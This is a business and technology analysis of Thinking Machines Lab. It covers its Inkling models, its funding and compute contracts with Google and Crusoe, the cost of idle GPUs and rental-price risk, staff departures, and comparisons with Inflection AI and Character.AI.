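Inkling 2 Mini is small enough to run on a laptop. It sends each token through half of its layers three times, so it does more computation without more memory for parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the model leads all open-weight models with fewer than 100 billion parameters on two benchmarks, one of them a coding test.

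Thinking Machines' small model, Inkling 2 Mini, scored 20 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, level with Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), each task cost $0.59 with Inkling and $3.53 with Qwen. Thinking Machines says that the model's repeated layers help it reach answers in fewer tokens, but in these tests it wrote about 38% more tokens than Qwen. It was still cheaper because each token took much less computation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a closed model, scored 28 at $0.15 per task, so customers who care only about price and quality have little reason to choose Inkling 2 Mini. It mainly appeals to customers who want to modify a model and run it on their own machines.

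It is unclear how much the Google contract contributed to these models. The lab trained the first Inkling on the same type of Nvidia rack that Google rents out, but does not appear to have said whose racks they were. At $4 per GPU-hour, the model's main training phase would have cost about $12 million, or 0.4% of a $3 billion contract. For Inkling 2 Small, the lab credits more efficient pre-training and a large reinforcement learning run, which included hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. Such a run can use a lot of computing power, but the lab has not published how much this one used.

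### Revenue and costs

The $2 billion seed round is the only investment in Thinking Machines with a published size. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation* cites a report from The Information that the lab had "at least a few hundred million dollars" in annualized revenue in September 2026. Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so the lab may not have earned that much over a whole year.

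Suppose, as a rough budget, that the lab earns $300 million a year and pays Google $1 billion, as it would under the illustrative three-year, $3 billion contract. Its contract with Crusoe adds $65 million. The lab advertises salaries of $350,000 to $475,000 for software engineers, so 150 employees at the middle of that range would cost about $62 million, not counting shares and benefits. The lab would then spend about $830 million a year more than it earns, and $2 billion would last less than two and a half years.

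The lab has surely spent some of its seed money, although Nvidia's investment in March added an undisclosed amount. If the new funding round closes at $5 billion, it would cover the same shortfall for another six years. But the lab also plans a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, which would use about as much power as 750,000 homes, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). At CoreWeave's 2025 revenue per gigawatt, $5 billion would rent that much capacity for only seven or eight months.

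In this budget, computing costs about 3.5 times the lab's revenue. To bring that down to 55%, as Anthropic had done by the first half of 2026, Thinking Machines would need to earn about $1.9 billion, more than six times the assumed $300 million.

Small models won't bring in that much money. Thinking Machines charges $0.50 per million output tokens for Inkling 2 Mini. To earn $1 billion a year from those tokens alone, it would have to sell about 5.5 trillion a day. Anyone with a suitable laptop can also run the model without paying the lab. Most of the growth would have to come from Tinker and from larger models that few customers can run themselves.

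The lab has not disclosed its cash balance, annual spending or profit margin on Tinker. Its payment schedule with Google is also unknown, and could matter as much as the total. For example, paying $500 million in the first year, $1 billion in the second and $1.5 billion in the third would give the lab more time to find customers than paying $1 billion each year.

### Who has left

*Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reported in November that a third of the lab's team had left. The figure probably comes from Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026), which reported in May that 13 of the 42 people on the *founding* team had left. Seven went to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to xAI. The lab had more than 150 employees by then, so those 13 people would have been less than 9% of its workforce.

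The losses were much heavier at the top, where four of the six co-founders have left, leaving Murati and John Schulman, the chief scientist. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* cites a report that Murati fired Barret Zoph in January for poor performance and for talking to competitors. Luke Metz and another researcher, Sam Schoenholz, resigned during the meeting where she announced the firing. OpenAI hired all three. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes the departures as part of a wider fight for AI researchers.

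Lilian Weng left in July because of stress and illness, then joined OpenAI within days, according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026). She left after the Google agreement, so more computing power did not end the departures.

Some of the co-founders have since changed jobs again. Zoph moved to Google DeepMind in August, so he now works for his old lab's supplier (机器之心, *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了*, 2026). Metz left OpenAI for Meta the same month (MediaPost, *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts*, 2026). In September, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Tulloch, the first co-founder to leave Thinking Machines, was changing jobs again too. Rapid job changes are evidently common among such researchers, not just at Thinking Machines.

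Business Insider gives two main reasons for the earlier departures. Competitors offered some founding employees hundreds of millions of dollars in cash and shares over several years. Many employees had also just passed their "one-year cliff," when they receive their first shares in the company. After that they receive more every month and can leave without losing what they have already earned.

The lab has also hired well. Besides Soumith Chintala, its chief technology officer, it recruited Kenny Yu from Meta's superintelligence group. The head of another start-up, Axiom Math, told Business Insider that Thinking Machines tries harder than any other company to hire her researchers.

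Staff turnover matters for a computing contract because the lab needs people to design useful experiments for the machines. The illustrative contract would provide about 190 GPUs for each of 150 employees. A few people who know how to run large training jobs may account for much of the GPU use, and they can leave long before the contract ends.

### What idle GPUs cost

At $4 per GPU-hour, the illustrative $3 billion contract covers 750 million GPU-hours. If Thinking Machines used only 60% of them, it would still pay the full price:

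cost per hour used = $4 ÷ 0.60 = $6.67

The 300 million idle hours would cost $1.2 billion, more than half the seed round. Usage could fall that low if a training method failed, Tinker's customers left, or the lab reserved more GPUs than its engineers were ready to use.

A lab can also waste money while its GPUs are busy. It might run experiments that weren't worth buying computing power for, because it has already paid for the hours. Recorded use would then be 100%, but each hour of useful work would cost more than $4.

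Tinker gives Thinking Machines some protection against idle GPUs. When its researchers need fewer GPUs, the company could in principle use the spare ones for customers' jobs and offer discounts on jobs that can wait for a quiet period. It could also use idle hours to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. But these measures work only for short gaps. Lower prices on Tinker would not fill 11,400 GPUs, 40% of the total, for three years unless many more developers wanted to fine-tune models.

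### When rental prices change

A long fixed-price contract gains value when rental prices rise and loses value when they fall. If the market price rose by a quarter, from $4 to $5, the same 750 million hours would cost $3.75 billion elsewhere, so the contract would save the lab $750 million. If the price fell to $3, the lab would pay $750 million more than the market rate. A 25% change from any other starting price would produce the same amounts, because a quarter of a $3 billion contract is $750 million.

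The table compares the contract with renting GPUs on demand for three years at several prices. The last column assumes that a lab renting on demand would pay only for the 60% it used.

| Market price per GPU-hour | Where the price comes from | Saving or loss at full use | Saving or loss at 60% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.31 | B200 in early March 2026, from Tunguz | −$1.27 billion | −$1.96 billion |
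| $3.00 | A quarter below $4 | −$0.75 billion | −$1.65 billion |
| $4.00 | Illustrative contract | $0 | −$1.20 billion |
| $4.95 | B200 around the time of the deal, from Tunguz | +$0.71 billion | −$0.77 billion |
| $5.00 | A quarter above $4 | +$0.75 billion | −$0.75 billion |
| $5.45 | November median for the newest GPUs, from Sarı | +$1.09 billion | −$0.55 billion |

At 60% use, the contract costs more than on-demand rental at every price in the table. Committing becomes cheaper only if the market price rises above $6.67. This comparison makes on-demand rental look better than it is, however, because a lab can rarely rent thousands of linked GPUs whenever it wants them.

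These figures also assume that the price changes on the first day and stays there. If it changed by 25% halfway through the contract, the gain or loss would be $375 million.

A 25% change is small next to the jump in B200 prices that spring. A lab that signed for $3 billion at $4.95 would lose $1.6 billion if the price immediately returned to $2.31.

New chips can reduce a contract's value even if the rental price of old ones doesn't fall. Suppose a Vera Rubin GPU rents for 50% more than a GB300 but does twice as much work. A competitor using the new chip would then pay 25% less for the same work. Thinking Machines would be at this disadvantage until its GB300 contract ended, unless it could exchange the machines.

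### Resale, deferral and renegotiation

A lab with more capacity than it needs can limit its losses in several ways, if its contract allows them. It is unknown whether Google's contract with Thinking Machines does.

The lab could sublet its GPUs. If it found a customer for all 300 million idle hours at $3 each, it would recover $900 million, cutting its $1.2 billion loss to $300 million. At $5 an hour, it would make a $300 million profit. SpaceX, which has its own AI models, already rents out computing power on a huge scale to Anthropic and Google. But SpaceX can rent out its machines directly, while a lab that rents from Google would probably need Google's permission to sublet. Google might not want a customer to undercut it with Google's own GPUs.

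Deferral means paying later or receiving the machines later. Anthropic can already postpone part of its TPU rent by giving Broadcom notes that carry 9% interest. If Thinking Machines postponed $400 million, one year's cost of the idle GPUs, on the same terms, it would owe about $37 million in interest after 12 months. Postponing payment helps a lab that expects new funding or customers soon, but only adds to the debt of a lab whose revenue has stopped growing.

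The companies could also renegotiate. Google might spread the $3 billion over five years instead of three, which would cut the lab's annual payments from $1 billion to $600 million. It might also let the lab swap some of its GPUs for TPUs, which probably earn Google more. OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft show that even very large contracts can be renegotiated, though the customer may have to promise more spending in return.

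All three options work best when GPUs are scarce. Google would then lose little by releasing the lab from part of its contract, because it could rent the machines to someone else. If demand for computing collapsed, many labs would want to leave their contracts at once, and their suppliers would have the most reason to refuse. Google might still accept lower payments if the lab would otherwise go bankrupt.

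### Why commit anyway?

The best reason for a young lab to sign a long contract is that it might not get the computing power otherwise. It was scarce in April 2026, and in an earlier shortage, start-ups that couldn't make long commitments struggled to get large clusters. Waiting six months for a cluster may be worse for a young lab than paying for idle GPUs, since other labs release better models in the meantime.

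A fixed price also makes planning easier. The illustrative contract covers about 21 million GPU-hours a month, which would cost $83 million at $4 each. On demand, the same hours would have cost $48 million a month at the B200's early March price and $103 million six weeks later, at the time of the deal. A company with $2 billion in seed funding can't easily absorb such a rapid increase. It may reasonably pay more than the lowest price to know what it will owe.

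Large clusters may also attract researchers, who often need thousands of GPUs to test an idea, but the evidence for this at Thinking Machines is weak. The lab kept hiring after March, but Business Insider attributes its appeal mainly to Murati's reputation, and the computing agreements evidently were not enough to keep everyone.

The agreement more plausibly helped the lab attract investors. Investors are unlikely to value a lab at $40 billion if it has no way to train large models. The Decoder reported that when the lab sought up to $5 billion in late 2025, it wanted the money partly to pay for computing. Less than five months after the Google agreement, The Information reported funding talks at a $40 billion valuation. Inkling's release and revenue growth probably impressed investors too, and Nvidia had its own reasons to take part.

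A lab needs chips to attract the investors whose money will pay for them. This arrangement can work for years if the lab's models improve and customers buy them. But if a funding round fails, the lab still owes its cloud provider for the computing capacity that was supposed to attract investors. Thinking Machines faced this risk in January, when the departures threatened its planned round at a $50 billion valuation.

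### The contract with Crusoe

Under the $65 million-a-year contract from September, Crusoe runs Inkling, two GLM models from China and models the lab has fine-tuned. ServerNews reports that the work runs on dedicated Nvidia B200 systems. The lab supplies a model and its performance requirements, and Crusoe operates the machines and guarantees a level of service.

At $4.95 per GPU per hour, the price would cover at most about 1,500 B200 GPUs for a year. The real number is probably lower, because Crusoe also runs the software. Myle Ott, who now leads the lab's machine learning infrastructure, said the service let the lab move quickly from testing to production and saved money it could put back into research. Crusoe published his comments, so they are as promotional as his praise of Google's software in April.

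The contract suggests that Thinking Machines did not have many idle GPUs at Google in September. A lab with thousands of unused GB300s would have had little reason to pay for older chips elsewhere. However, the lab may have wanted mainly Crusoe's staff, because running a service for customers at all hours takes a lot of engineers' time and the lab's team is small.

The contract also gives the lab an alternative to Google for inference, and Crusoe has reason to treat the lab well. Crusoe's managed inference business had just passed $100 million in annual contracted revenue, so Thinking Machines may account for more than half of it. The two companies were also discussing using batch inference, in which a model processes a large queue of requests without a user waiting, to produce synthetic data. But the lab could not easily move its large training runs to Crusoe under this agreement, and it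 still depends on Nvidia, whose chips both Google and Crusoe use.

### Inflection AI and Character.AI

Two earlier labs also raised a lot of money and arranged large amounts of computing power, but then lost their leaders to much bigger companies. One was Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi and whose co-founders included Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, and announced plans with CoreWeave and Nvidia for a cluster of 22,000 H100 GPUs. Nvidia was both an investor and a supplier, as it is for Thinking Machines.

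In March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection then turned to selling AI to businesses. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the deal and found that Pi had only a small share of British chatbot use and had struggled to keep gaining users. This suggests that Inflection's product business was weak, but it does not show that the cost of the GPU cluster forced the deal.

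Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters, is closer to Thinking Machines in some ways. It rented both TPUs and Nvidia GPUs from Google Cloud, and Andreessen Horowitz led a 2023 funding round that valued the company at $1 billion. In August 2024, Google hired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with some of its researchers, and paid to license the company's technology. Character.AI continued without them and began to rely more on other companies' models.

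Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Futurism reported that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3% of its 2023 valuation. The lawsuits are a more obvious source of trouble than its computing bills, and there is no good evidence that its Google Cloud contract caused the bankruptcy.

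Thinking Machines has a different business from either company. It sells tools to developers and other businesses, so it doesn't need to win over millions of consumers, and it is less exposed to lawsuits like those against Character.AI. But as with Inflection, a richer company can hire its best people without buying the lab. Meta considered buying Thinking Machines in 2025, according to a report that Business Insider cites, and later hired seven members of its founding team.

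A company that bought Thinking Machines would normally take on its debts and its contract with Google. If it hired most of the researchers instead, the contract would stay with the lab, whose remaining employees would have fewer ideas for using the GPUs and less chance of raising money to pay for them. If the lab went bankrupt in the US, it could generally reject the contract, and Google would have to claim its losses alongside the other creditors.
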